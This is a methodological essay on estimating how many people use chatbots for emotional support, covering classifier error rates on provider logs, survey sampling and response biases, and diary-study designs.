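A classifier that checks every message has many chances to mislabel a conversation. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary messages, its errors are independent, and one flagged message marks the whole conversation, the chance of wrongly marking a conversation of *n* ordinary messages is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Messages in the conversation | Chance of at least one false alarm |
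|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |

This assumes that errors on different messages are independent. They probably cluster, because someone who calls everybody "love" will trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so the real figures would be lower. Even so, heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this bias alone could make them look more emotional than light users.

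Phang and colleagues point out the problem in their own trial, where classifiers judged each message separately and one hit marked the conversation. To test how much it mattered, they replaced the yes-or-no mark with a score. They chose a standard length of *K* messages and asked how often a random draw of *K* messages from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. If *N* is the number of messages and *m* the number flagged, the score for a conversation of at least *K* messages is

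1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *K* set at 10, a single flag in a 50-message conversation scores 0.2 instead of 1. An innocent 50-message conversation then scores 0.05 on average, the same as a 10-message one, where it previously had a 22% chance of being marked.

A drawback of the adjustment is that a real confession made once in a long chat gets the same score as a false alarm, 0.2. In the trial, the heaviest users scored relatively lower after the adjustment, but the pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same. Phang and colleagues kept the unadjusted marks for their main results because those are easier to interpret. In their analysis of conversations on ChatGPT itself, the model read each whole conversation and answered once, so errors on separate messages could not add up.

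Someone who has 100 conversations a year is far more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once than someone who has five, so "flagged at least once" is a poor definition of an emotional user unless specificity is extremely high.

### What Anthropic's validation measured

Anthropic first tuned its prompts on WildChat until Claude and the human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. The final check used conversations that users had opted to share, for example in feedback or bug reports. Three raters labelled 11 of these separately and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 independently. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time for conversation type, as mentioned earlier, 93.9% for the content-creation screen, and 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user.

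Anthropic tested its sentiment classifier separately, on public benchmarks. It correctly labelled 92.4% of film reviews, which were either positive or negative, but only 67.6% of tweets, which could also be neutral. The best published system scored 73.4% on the tweets. The 2.9% figure does not depend on this classifier, which Anthropic used to compare users' mood at the start and end of conversations. That comparison can tolerate many errors as long as the classifier makes the same ones at both ends.

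The 84.3% agreement figure combines missed emotional conversations with false alarms, so it gives neither sensitivity nor specificity. For example, a classifier might get 85 right in a test on 50 emotional and 50 ordinary conversations. If all 15 mistakes are misses, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 100%, and if all 15 are false alarms, the figures are reversed. In traffic where 2% of conversations are emotional, the first classifier would label 1.4% as emotional and the second about 31%.

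We can rule out the second kind of error, since a classifier that flagged 2.9% of Claude's traffic must have been right about at least 97.1% of the ordinary conversations. The 84.3% is therefore far too low to be the specificity on ordinary traffic. Some of the disagreements may not affect the total, because if a rater chose coaching and Claude chose interpersonal advice, the conversation counts as emotional either way.

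Other disagreements come from the definitions. Anthropic's prompts don't count help with a personal letter to a friend as content creation, so it passes the screen, but they classify comforting messages written for other people as "other". Sensible raters could disagree about the woman who asks for help apologising to her sister, because her request falls somewhere between the two.

The opted-in conversations may also differ from the rest. A user who reports a bug has usually just seen something go wrong, and a man who has described his affair to a chatbot has good reason not to send the transcript to the company. The emotional conversations people are willing to share may be milder or more clear-cut, and so easier to label.

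A sample of 100 ordinary conversations would have contained only about three emotional ones, too few to measure sensitivity. Even if Claude had labelled all the others correctly, the false alarm rate could still have been as high as about 3%, enough to explain the whole 2.9%.

Later work hasn't always done better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses Claude to rate conversations for signs that chatbots disempower their users, compared 350 ratings from 50 conversations with a human's. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, the chosen model matched the human exactly on 74.29% of ratings and came within one step on 96.29%. The second figure counts "none" and "mild" as agreeing, although the difference between them decides whether a conversation is a case at all. The study validated its labels for actual disempowerment less thoroughly because cases were so rare, although rare behaviour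 needs the most checking.

### When error rates do not carry over

Precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, depends on how common the behaviour is in the test set. Nguyen and colleagues tested a detector for each of their 14 behaviours on sets containing four non-examples for every example. On such a set, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 92%. If only 1% of messages showed the behaviour, its precision would be about 31%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their precision figures as estimates for ordinary conversations. Half of their non-examples were deliberately hard ones that showed another of the 14 behaviours, so false alarms might be rarer in ordinary conversations than in the test.

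Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one detector that met the standard. For the other two, saying that one doesn't need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the chatbot, no detector found any examples. The test included only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few to show how well the detectors would do on more. But compulsive return is one of the main signs of emotional dependence, and no formula can correct a count from a classifier that never detects the behaviour.

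Measuring sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them is risky, even though they don't depend directly on how common the behaviour is. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. The correction for grading errors divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. On biology questions, this value was 0.38 for one grader on one model's answers and 0.09 for the same grader on another's. When the correction used shared error rates for two models, it could rank the worse one first with high confidence.

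A comparison of age groups could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that 2% of both adults' and teenagers' conversations are emotional, and that the classifier catches 85% of these in each group. Because it misreads teenage slang, its false alarm rate is 2% for teenagers and 1% for adults. It will label 3.7% of teenagers' conversations and 2.7% of adults' as emotional. Correcting both figures with the adults' error rates gives 3.2% and 2.0%, which widens the gap slightly and makes it look more reliable.

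Statisticians disagree about which correction to use. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defends the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays valid when the behaviour is more common in the labelled sample than in the full data, provided the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in both. The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the share of all the data that the classifier flags and subtracts its average error in a sample that people have labelled. If the classifier flags 3.7% of all the data, and flags 1.7 percentage points more of the sample than people do, the estimate is 2.0%.

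Fiedler found this method steadier when the classifier is poor, but it needs a labelled sample from the data being measured. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared both approaches in simulations, but only for true shares between 10% and 90%, so its results may not hold for rare behaviour. For chat logs, the choice mostly depends on where the labelled conversations come from. Researchers who can label a sample of the logs themselves don't need to assume constant error rates, but those whose only labelled conversations come from WildChat or donations must use the older formula and state that assumption.

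### A validation procedure

The best check uses the conversations that the percentage describes. The provider draws one random sample from the conversations the classifier flagged and another from those it did not flag, because a single random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 29 flagged conversations. The table shows a made-up example of this check for 100,000 conversations.

| Classifier's label | Conversations | Checked by people | Truly emotional | Estimated emotional total |
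|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 2,900 | 500 | 330 (66%) | 1,914 |
| Not emotional | 97,100 | 2,000 | 7 (0.35%) | 340 |

An estimated 2,254 of the 100,000 conversations, or 2.3%, are emotional. The 66% is the classifier's precision. Its sensitivity is 85%, because it caught 1,914 of the estimated 2,254 emotional conversations. Its specificity is 99%, because it wrongly flagged only 986 of about 97,700 ordinary conversations.

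The sample of unflagged conversations needs to be large because each one represents many others. Seven misses in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.14% and 0.72%, so sensitivity could be from 73% to 93%. Specificity is much more certain, at 98.9% to 99.1%. Allowing for both sources of error, the true share lies between about 2.0% and 2.6%. If people had instead labelled 2,500 randomly chosen conversations without using the classifier, the interval would have been 1.7% to 2.9%.

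Reviewers should label a shuffled mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing what the classifier decided. At least two people should label each conversation, so that readers can see how often humans agree. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) used two blind reviewers to check a classifier of chatbot use. The classifier's agreement with their consensus was 0.743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier also agreed with one reviewer more often than the two reviewers agreed with each other. When humans disagree that much, a better prompt won't help until the definition is clearer.

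This step conflicts with the promise that no person reads the conversations. One solution is to ask the users in both samples for permission. Some will refuse, but the provider already has the classifier's label for everyone it asked, so it can at least report whether users with flagged conversations refused more often.

The report should give both error rates with their intervals, the number of conversations behind each, and the raw share beside the corrected one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good model, although its subject is peer review. It publishes the counts behind its sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), recalculates the correction 10,000 times with resampled data to get an interval, and states that it assumes constant error rates. But its sample would be much too small for measuring emotional use. With three false alarms in 94, the correction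 would turn an observed share of 2.9% into a negative number.

Changing the labelling model or its prompt creates a new classifier with its own error rates, so the provider has to repeat the check. Dobi and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by more than ten percentage points between leading models given the same task. Pinterest therefore tests every model update against examples that its policy experts have labelled, and sends a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers. A chatbot provider also has to repeat the check when the chatbot changes, because a warmer or colder chatbot changes what users write and may change which conversations the classifier gets wrong.

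## Asking the population by survey

Provider logs cover accounts on one service, whereas a survey can count people, whichever chatbots they use. A survey also reaches people who never use a chatbot, and they must be included when calculating a share of all adults.

Estimates of emotional chatbot use in published surveys range from 4% of adults to more than half. Much of that spread comes from researchers' choices about whom to count, how to find them, what to ask and what period to cover. The rest comes from how people answer.

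### Whom to count

In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov surveyed American internet users for Elon University. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classify 27% of them as AI companion users. The illustrated report on the same poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), describes the 27% as a share of internet users on one page and of US adults on another. Nearly all American adults are online, so this slip changes the figure by only about a percentage point.

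The percentage depends heavily on whether the base is all adults or only chatbot users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Among chatbot users, 20% used them for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship. Because only 49% of adults used chatbots, the shares of all adults were 10% and 4%.

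Other surveys report rates only among users. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) reports that 31% of regular users turned to these models for personal and emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, used it for mental health support.

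Turning such figures into a share of adults requires knowing how many adults use chatbots, and pollsters disagree about that too. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 65% of US adults in Elon University's May 2026 survey had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew found that 49% ever used a chatbot. Growth can hardly explain the 16-point gap, because Elon's weekly figure had risen by only 13 points since early 2025. If a fifth of users seek emotional support, that is 10% of adults using Pew's figure and 13% using Elon's.

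Adult surveys also leave out teenagers. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) surveyed people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, and limited their claims to English speakers with internet access.

### Random invitations and volunteers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Pew recruits its American Trends Panel from randomly chosen home addresses and surveys the members repeatedly. McBain and colleagues used two panels of this kind, from the research organisation RAND and the polling firm Ipsos.

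Most people contacted for a survey don't take part. In Pew's case, 12% answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join its panel agreed, 40% of those who joined were still active in February 2026, and 87% of the members sampled completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

Even with 97% missing, random invitation prevents people from volunteering because a topic excites them or because they want the money. In *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), Pew's Courtney Kennedy also explains that people can't create several accounts on a panel recruited this way. The members joined to answer questions about politics, religion and many other topics, so their reasons for joining probably had little to do with chatbots.

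An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Researchers try to make the sample resemble the population. YouGov interviewed 4,268 people for Elon and kept the 4,031 whose gender, age, race and education best matched a sample from a large census survey. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, recruited 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 from CloudResearch's online platform, Connect, with quotas for sex, age, race and ethnicity.

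Opt-in panels are cheap and good at finding people with uncommon habits. It took Elon University five days to recruit 1,000 companion users for in-depth questioning. By contrast, Pew's 5,119 respondents included only about 200 people who used chatbots for companionship, too few to compare groups such as older and younger men.

### When 250,000 answers are worth ten

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that the error of any sample average is exactly the product of three quantities:

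error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering the survey and having the behaviour. The fraction *f* is the sample size divided by the population size. The last term, σ, measures how much the behaviour varies in the population. For a yes-or-no behaviour with a true share *p*, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about 1/√*N* in a population of *N* people. Substituting this into the formula cancels *N* and leaves the usual margin of error. When people select themselves, ρ doesn't shrink as the population grows, and the middle term can be very large.

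Suppose that 10% of 260 million American adults use chatbots emotionally, 250,000 people answer a survey, and ρ is 0.005. The middle term is about 32 and σ is 0.3, so the error is 4.8 percentage points and the survey estimate is 14.8%. A random sample of 39 people would typically be off by about as much. In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that emotional users were 1.6 times as likely as others to answer, which is quite an ordinary difference.

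Valerie Bradley, Meng and colleagues measured this effect in American vaccine surveys, in a study that *Nature* published in 2021. They could check the surveys against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's count of vaccinations. A survey that reached people through Facebook collected about 250,000 answers a week, but in May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. At one point, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of about ten people. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 answers per wave, was 14 points too high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos followed the true figure much more closely with about 1,000 people a week, drawn from the Ipsos panel that McBain and colleagues later used.

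The Census Bureau drew its addresses at random, but only 6% to 8% of the people invited answered. Random invitations therefore don't guarantee an accurate estimate, and the response rate isn't a reliable guide to the error. The error depends on whether the people who answer differ from the rest in the behaviour being measured, and there is no official count of emotional chatbot use to check against.

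### What to ask, and about when

Elon's 27% figure for AI companion users includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Six concern feelings, company or private life: sharing experiences, asking for personal advice, seeking company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations the person might face, and romantic chat. The seventh is amusement, so someone who used AI only for amusement is included.

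Amusement was also the most common purpose, at 66% of the group, followed by personal advice at 38%. If amusement were not counted, the share of internet users would be between 10% and 27%, depending on how much the other purposes overlap.

Elon's results are much closer to Pew's when broken down by purpose. Multiplying Elon's 27% total by the share for each purpose gives about 10% of internet users who sought personal advice, 9% who discussed their feelings, and 5% who turned to AI when lonely. Pew found 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The periods and panels differ, so some of this agreement may be luck, but most of the difference between the headline figures of 27% and 10% comes from which uses each pollster listed.

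McBain and colleagues asked a narrower question. They avoided the term "mental health" because some respondents were only 12, and instead asked whether people had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Of the respondents, 13.1% said they had.

At the other extreme, Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of 507 adults in a George Mason University survey used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Asking a chatbot for a breathing exercise or a less hectic timetable would count. But 53.6% is more than the 49% in Pew's survey who used chatbots for any purpose, so the broad wording can't fully explain the high figure.

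Wording can also shift slightly after the survey, when the results are reported. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) covers a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It first reports that 33% "had an AI companion" and later that 33% had used AI as a companion. Someone who chatted with ChatGPT one evening out of boredom could agree with the second statement but not the first.

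Survey questions need to define the period as carefully as the behaviour. Pew asks whether people "ever use" chatbots for a purpose, without giving a time period, so one person will count something she tried a year ago and another will answer no because she has stopped. The AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people in the UK about the past year. In its report, 33% had used chatbots for emotional purposes, although its summary gives the figure as "over a third".

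For emotional reliance, how often people use AI matters more than how many use it. The Institute reports that 8% used AI for emotional purposes every week and 4% every day. Its wording doesn't make clear whether the 8% includes the daily users, so the share who used it this way at least weekly could be 8% or 12%.

Ueda and colleagues asked on how many days in a typical week people used AI tools to "discuss or deal with" their mental health concerns. A week is short enough to remember, but few people have a typical week. Someone who talked to ChatGPT nightly during a divorce in March may describe those weeks when surveyed in October. Others remember a memorable event as more recent than it was, so they count a conversation from 14 months ago as part of "the past year". Asking about the last seven days relies less on memory but misses more occasional users.

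Survey labels can also overstate what respondents reported. Ueda and colleagues describe their heavy users, 5.5% of the sample, as regularly spending hours on these conversations. But their definition includes people who used AI daily, apparently for any length of time, so someone who used it for five minutes every morning would count.

### Answers from people who don't read the question

Some respondents click through a survey to collect the payment. If a share *c* of them answer without reading and say yes with probability *y*, the survey shows:

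observed share = (1 − *c*) × true share + *c* × *y*

Suppose that 4% of people use chatbots for companionship, and that 6% of survey respondents aren't paying attention and say yes at random half the time. The estimate would be 0.94 × 4% + 0.06 × 50%, or 6.8%, and nearly half of the reported companionship use would come from inattentive respondents. If the true share were 40%, the same respondents would raise the estimate only to 40.6%, so the problem is much worse for rare behaviours.

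The assumption is not extreme. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew test on 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. The questionnaire asked about four things that practically nobody has done. Of the respondents, 6% claimed to use a social network that Pew had invented, 9% to have received payments from a federal agency that closed in 1920, 10% to have visited the International Space Station, and 8% to have served on a Polar-class icebreaker. In all, 18% claimed at least one.

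A behaviour with a true rate of zero would therefore appear to have a rate of 6% to 10% in such a sample. If the same survey had found that 8% of respondents used AI for companionship, that result would not have been evidence that anyone did.

People on probability panels rarely say yes to many questions about uncommon things. In a 2023 comparison that Mercer cites, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, most of which asked about uncommon things, compared with between 1% and 2% of respondents on probability panels.

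Careless respondents also tend to claim to be young. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll for *The Economist* in which one in five young Americans said the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the real figure at about 3%, according to UnHerd. In another opt-in survey, reported by WPXI, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. An opt-in survey could therefore find emotional chatbot use concentrated among the young even if it were not. The concentration is probably real, however, because Pew's probability panel also found that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots this way, twice the share among all adults.

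Mercer compared three ways to remove careless respondents. Before screening, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut that to 1%. An automated check by CloudResearch cut it to 2% but flagged nearly half the sample. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register raised the share to 12%, because many honest people had declined to give their names.

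Screening out careless respondents doesn't make a volunteer sample representative. Before screening, reported votes in the 2024 election were tied between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, though Trump won by about two points. After screening, Harris led by three to seven points, depending on the method. The careless respondents had mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, which hid a surplus of Harris voters among the careful ones.

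Ueda and colleagues checked for careless respondents and found five people who finished in under a minute and 11 who gave the same answer throughout two blocks of questions. Mercer warns that such checks miss most careless respondents. A trap question would have been a better test and would have added one line to the questionnaire.

### Answers people would rather not give

Even attentive respondents may hide their chatbot use. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of Americans in a Pew survey said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. Someone who expects to be judged for using chatbots this way has a reason to deny it.

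Researchers can make it easier for people to answer honestly by letting them respond on a screen rather than to an interviewer, as nearly all of these surveys did. It also helps to describe the behaviour without labelling it, as McBain and colleagues did when they asked about feeling sad rather than about mental health. Comparing people's answers with their logs can show how much they leave out, but only for those who agree to share their logs.

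Another remedy is the list experiment, which lets people admit something without anyone knowing they did. The researcher splits the sample at random. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "I borrowed a library book this month" and "I cooked for friends this month". The other half sees the same four plus a fifth, "I talked to a chatbot this month because I felt lonely". Everyone reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.95, the difference of 0.15 means about 15% talked to a chatbot out of loneliness. If only 10% say so when asked directly, about a third of the people who did it seem to be hiding it.

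The harmless statements should include some that are rarely true of the same person, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her.

The privacy also makes the result much less precise. With 1,000 people in each half, and counts that typically vary by about 1 from person to person, the 95% margin is nearly 9 points. The 15% could therefore be as low as 6% or as high as 24%, a range that includes the 10% from the direct question. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 38,000 people, compared with fewer than 900 for a direct question about a behaviour that 10% of people report.

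A list does not protect against careless answers either. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, a difference of half a point. If 6% of respondents are careless and the true share is 4%, the estimate is 6.8%, the same as with the yes-or-no question. Adding a fifth statement that cannot be true of anyone to the shorter list makes the two lists equally long and removes this error.

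Whether a list experiment is worth its drawbacks depends on how ashamed people are. In 2020 the political scientists Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled 30 years of list experiments and found that concealment usually biased direct answers by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects hardly at all. But the surveys above all asked directly, and if Pew's companionship figure were 5 points too low, the true figure would be more than double Pew's.

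### Weights and margins

Weighting can change an estimate even after matching. Of the 4,031 people in Elon's survey, 1,000 (25%) were companion users, and weighting raised this share to 27%. Ueda and colleagues applied no weights because they wanted to compare groups, not estimate a national share.

Pew weights its panel on age, sex, education and race, and also on how often people go online, whether they volunteer, their religion and their vote. People who join a panel probably differ from others in such ways, and how often they go online is clearly relevant to chatbot use. As with forum posts, weighting does not remove differences within each group.

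Unequal weights make survey estimates less precise. People aged 18 to 21 made up 147 of McBain and colleagues' 1,058 respondents but 37% of the population the survey represents. Their rate of use was 22.2%, so they account for over 60% of the estimated users, and that part of the estimate depends on roughly 33 people who said yes. The margin of error on the 22.2% is at least 6.7 points. For the overall rate of 13.1%, the usual formula gives a margin of 2.0 points, and allowing for the age weights raises it to about 2.7.

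Pew's margin of error of 1.6 points for all adults already allows for weighting, but it applies to a share of 50%. For any other share *p*, the margin is 1.6 × 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)) points, which is about 1.0 point for the 10% who sought emotional support and 0.6 for the 4% who sought companionship.

Elon's published margin of error of 3.68 points applies to findings about the 1,000 companion users, such as that 31% consider their chatbot a friend. The 27% is a share of all 4,031 respondents, so its margin is about 1.4 points by the usual formula, or 1.6 if weighting reduced precision as much in the full sample as it did among the 1,000. Applying the 3.68-point margin to the 27% makes that figure look less precise than these estimates suggest.

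All these margins measure random error, not bias. For an opt-in panel, they are valid only if matching and weighting have made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample.

### The surveys side by side

| Source | People who answered | Recruitment | Behaviour and period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,058 in the US aged 12–21, early 2025 | Probability panels | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13.1% |
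| AI Security Institute | 2,028 in the UK | "Census-representative"; no recruitment method given | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction, past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 in the US aged 18–49, October 2025 | Opt-in panel with quotas, unweighted | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns, typical week | 35.2% (5.5% heavy users) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Probability panel | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
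| Gottfried and colleagues | The same | The same | Companionship, ever | 4% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US internet users, May 2026 | Opt-in panel, matched and weighted | Any of seven purposes, including amusement, past six months | 27% |
| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Online survey | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The surveys known to use probability panels give the low figures, but they also asked the narrower questions, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the panel and how much from the wording. Elon's breakdown is the best evidence on this point, because its opt-in sample gave figures near Pew's for similar purposes.

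Age accounts for some of the other differences. McBain and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 8% among those under 18. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports 12% from a Pew survey published a year after McBain and colleagues' fieldwork. The gap could be due to growth over that year or to the surveys asking different questions.

The widest gap is between the two weekly figures, 8% in the UK and 35% in the US. Ueda and colleagues left out everyone over 49, and older people use chatbots less. In Elon's survey, the share among people under 50 was about 1.4 times the share among all adults. The ratio is roughly the same in Pew's data, where about 14% of people under 50 sought emotional support, compared with 10% overall. Multiplying the Institute's 8% by 1.4 gives an estimate of 11% for people under 50. If the 8% doesn't include the Institute's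 daily users, the total is 12%, and the estimate rises to 17%.

Country probably explains little. Gallup's young respondents in the US, the UK and Canada all used AI less than those elsewhere, with only 20% using it daily. This evidence is indirect, because no survey here asked adults in both countries the same emotional question.

Wording could explain more. Ueda and colleagues told respondents that mental health concerns ranged from personal difficulties to mental health conditions, and "deal with" could include looking up a medicine's side effects. In Pew's survey, twice as many adults used chatbots for medical advice as for emotional support. On that basis, doubling the UK figure to adjust for wording is generous, because the Institute's question also counted social interaction, which Ueda's did not. Doubling gives 22%, or 34% on the higher reading.

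Careless answers could add several percentage points to the estimate. On a five-option scale from "0 days" to "every day", a random click would indicate some use four times out of five. If 18% of Ueda's respondents had answered at random, the same share that failed Pew's trap questions, the true share of users among the rest would still have been about 25%.

The result may also depend on who took part. The invitation mentioned attitudes to seeking help with mental health, and 70% of those who accepted had seen a mental health professional at some time. People who do paid tasks online are also likely to use chatbots more than most. If the true weekly share among Americans aged 18 to 49 were 15%, the survey would find 35% only if people who use AI in this way were about three times as likely as others to take part.

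Pew's figures make it very hard to believe that 35% of American adults under 50 discuss their mental health with a chatbot every week. Four months after Ueda's survey, 63% of that age group used a chatbot at all, so more than half of those users would have to do so. In Pew's survey, only a fifth of chatbot users of all ages ever sought emotional support or advice from one. Ueda and colleagues also warn against reading their percentages as national estimates.

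## Following people with diaries

A survey question about a typical week, such as the one Ueda and colleagues asked, relies on memory and reduces very different weeks to one number. In a diary study, participants instead report their behaviour or mood repeatedly, close to when it happens.

### Three schedules for reporting

*The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, a systematic review, describes three common ways to schedule self-reports. In a daily diary, participants report at a fixed interval, usually once a day. In experience sampling, a phone prompts them at random times to say what they are doing or feeling. In event-based sampling, they report whenever a particular event happens, such as a conversation with a chatbot.

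A daily diary covers every day, including days when the person didn't open a chatbot. It still relies on a few hours of memory, so a bad afternoon may affect how someone writing at ten in the evening describes her morning.

Experience sampling shortens that delay almost to nothing. Because participants don't choose the moments, their reports also give a fair sample of their waking hours, including the hour before they turned to the chatbot. But a random prompt rarely arrives during a conversation. If someone has 12 conversations of 15 minutes in 28 days and is awake for 16 hours a day, conversations take up 0.67% of her waking time. With five prompts a day she receives 140, and on average about one of them would arrive while she is talking to the chatbot. Researchers can ask what has happened since the last prompt, but participants then have to rely on some recall.

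Prompts can also miss the hours of heaviest use. Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, logged the use of a support app by students at a Swiss university and found that it peaked early in the morning and late at night. Prompts sent only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. would miss those conversations unless the first prompt of the day asked about the night.

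Event-based reports give the most detail about each conversation, such as what set it off and whether it helped. But they leave out the times when the same person was just as upset and called her brother instead of using the chatbot.

### Two people with 12 conversations each

Suppose Leila and Ruth each have 12 supportive conversations with a chatbot in 28 days. Leila has two on each of her six worst days, while Ruth has one on each of 12 ordinary days. Both rate their mood every evening from 0 to 10.

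| | Leila | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive conversations | 12 | 12 |
| Days with a conversation | 6 | 12 |
| Average mood over 28 days | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Average mood on days with a conversation | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Average mood on other days | 7.0 | 6.0 |

In an end-of-month survey, both women would report 12 conversations and a mood of about 6, so they would look identical. A survey that asked about days instead of conversations would make Ruth look twice as reliant as Leila. Only the last two rows distinguish them, and filling in those rows requires daily reports.

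An event-based diary would record mood only when someone used the chatbot. Leila's 12 entries would show a mood of 2 and Ruth's a mood of 6, but without entries for the other 22 days, nobody could tell whether Leila had turned to the chatbot on unusually bad days or felt that low all month.

Both women rely on the chatbot emotionally, since both turn to it repeatedly for support. The diary doesn't show which of them is closer to emotional dependence. Leila may have other people and things that help her in a crisis, or she may have only the chatbot. Ruth may simply enjoy her quarter of an hour with it, or she may have tried to give it up. To find out, researchers would have to ask both women each day whether they had contacted anyone else, whether they had tried to stay away from the chatbot, and how they felt if they couldn't get through to it.

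### Within one person and between people

Leila's diary shows a within-person pattern, a link between things that vary from day to day in the same person. A between-person pattern is a link between differences among people. For example, people who use chatbots more might be lonelier on average than people who use them less. A single survey can show only between-person patterns, because each respondent answers only once.

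The two patterns can run in opposite directions. Statisticians separate them by splitting each person's use into her usual level and that day's departure from it:

loneliness on a day = *a* + *B* × usual use + *W* × (use that day − usual use) + personal difference + daily noise

*B* is the between-person pattern and *W* is the within-person one. Suppose *a* is 3, *B* is 3 and *W* is −1, with loneliness rated from 0 to 10 and use counted in conversations a day. People who never use a chatbot have an average loneliness of 3, and people who average one conversation a day have an average of 6. But someone who averages one conversation a day would rate her loneliness 5 on a day when she has two and 7 on a day when she has none.

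A journalist could wrongly conclude from *B* alone that chatbots make people lonely, or from *W* alone that they cure loneliness. *B* could be positive only because lonely people seek out chatbots. *W* is safer in one respect, because it compares each person with herself and so removes the influence of her personality, income or upbringing. It doesn't remove the influence of things that change from day to day. Leila's mood is five points lower on chatbot days because she turns to the chatbot on bad days, so it would be a mistake to blame the conversations.

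With several reports a day, a researcher can see the order of events and check whether a low mood in the morning predicts a chatbot conversation in the evening, and whether that conversation predicts the next morning's mood.

The time between using a chatbot and measuring its effect matters too. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that in a week-long study people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. Using one could still be harmful over a year if the relief leads people to see their friends less.

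### Diary studies so far

Few researchers have used these designs to follow people who already turn to chatbots for emotional support, and their studies are small. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, came closest to following such use as it happened. They recruited adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly and were not taking mental health medication. For two weeks, participants filled in a 12-question form within a few hours of each supportive conversation and could attach the transcript.

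Of 178 people who expressed interest, 61 were eligible, 32 started and 24 finished. They provided 92 diary entries and 75 transcripts. All 24 mentioned convenience as a reason for using a chatbot, including that it was available when people weren't.

The 92 entries would be a poor measure of how often these people sought support. The researchers asked each of the 24 participants for at least three entries, and the average was 3.8. Some participants probably had only three or four support conversations in a fortnight, while others may have stopped reporting once they had met the minimum. Participants who submitted more entries received a larger voucher (£30 to £39), which gave them a small reason to have another conversation. These limits matter little for the study's purpose, which was to learn how people come to trust a chatbot.

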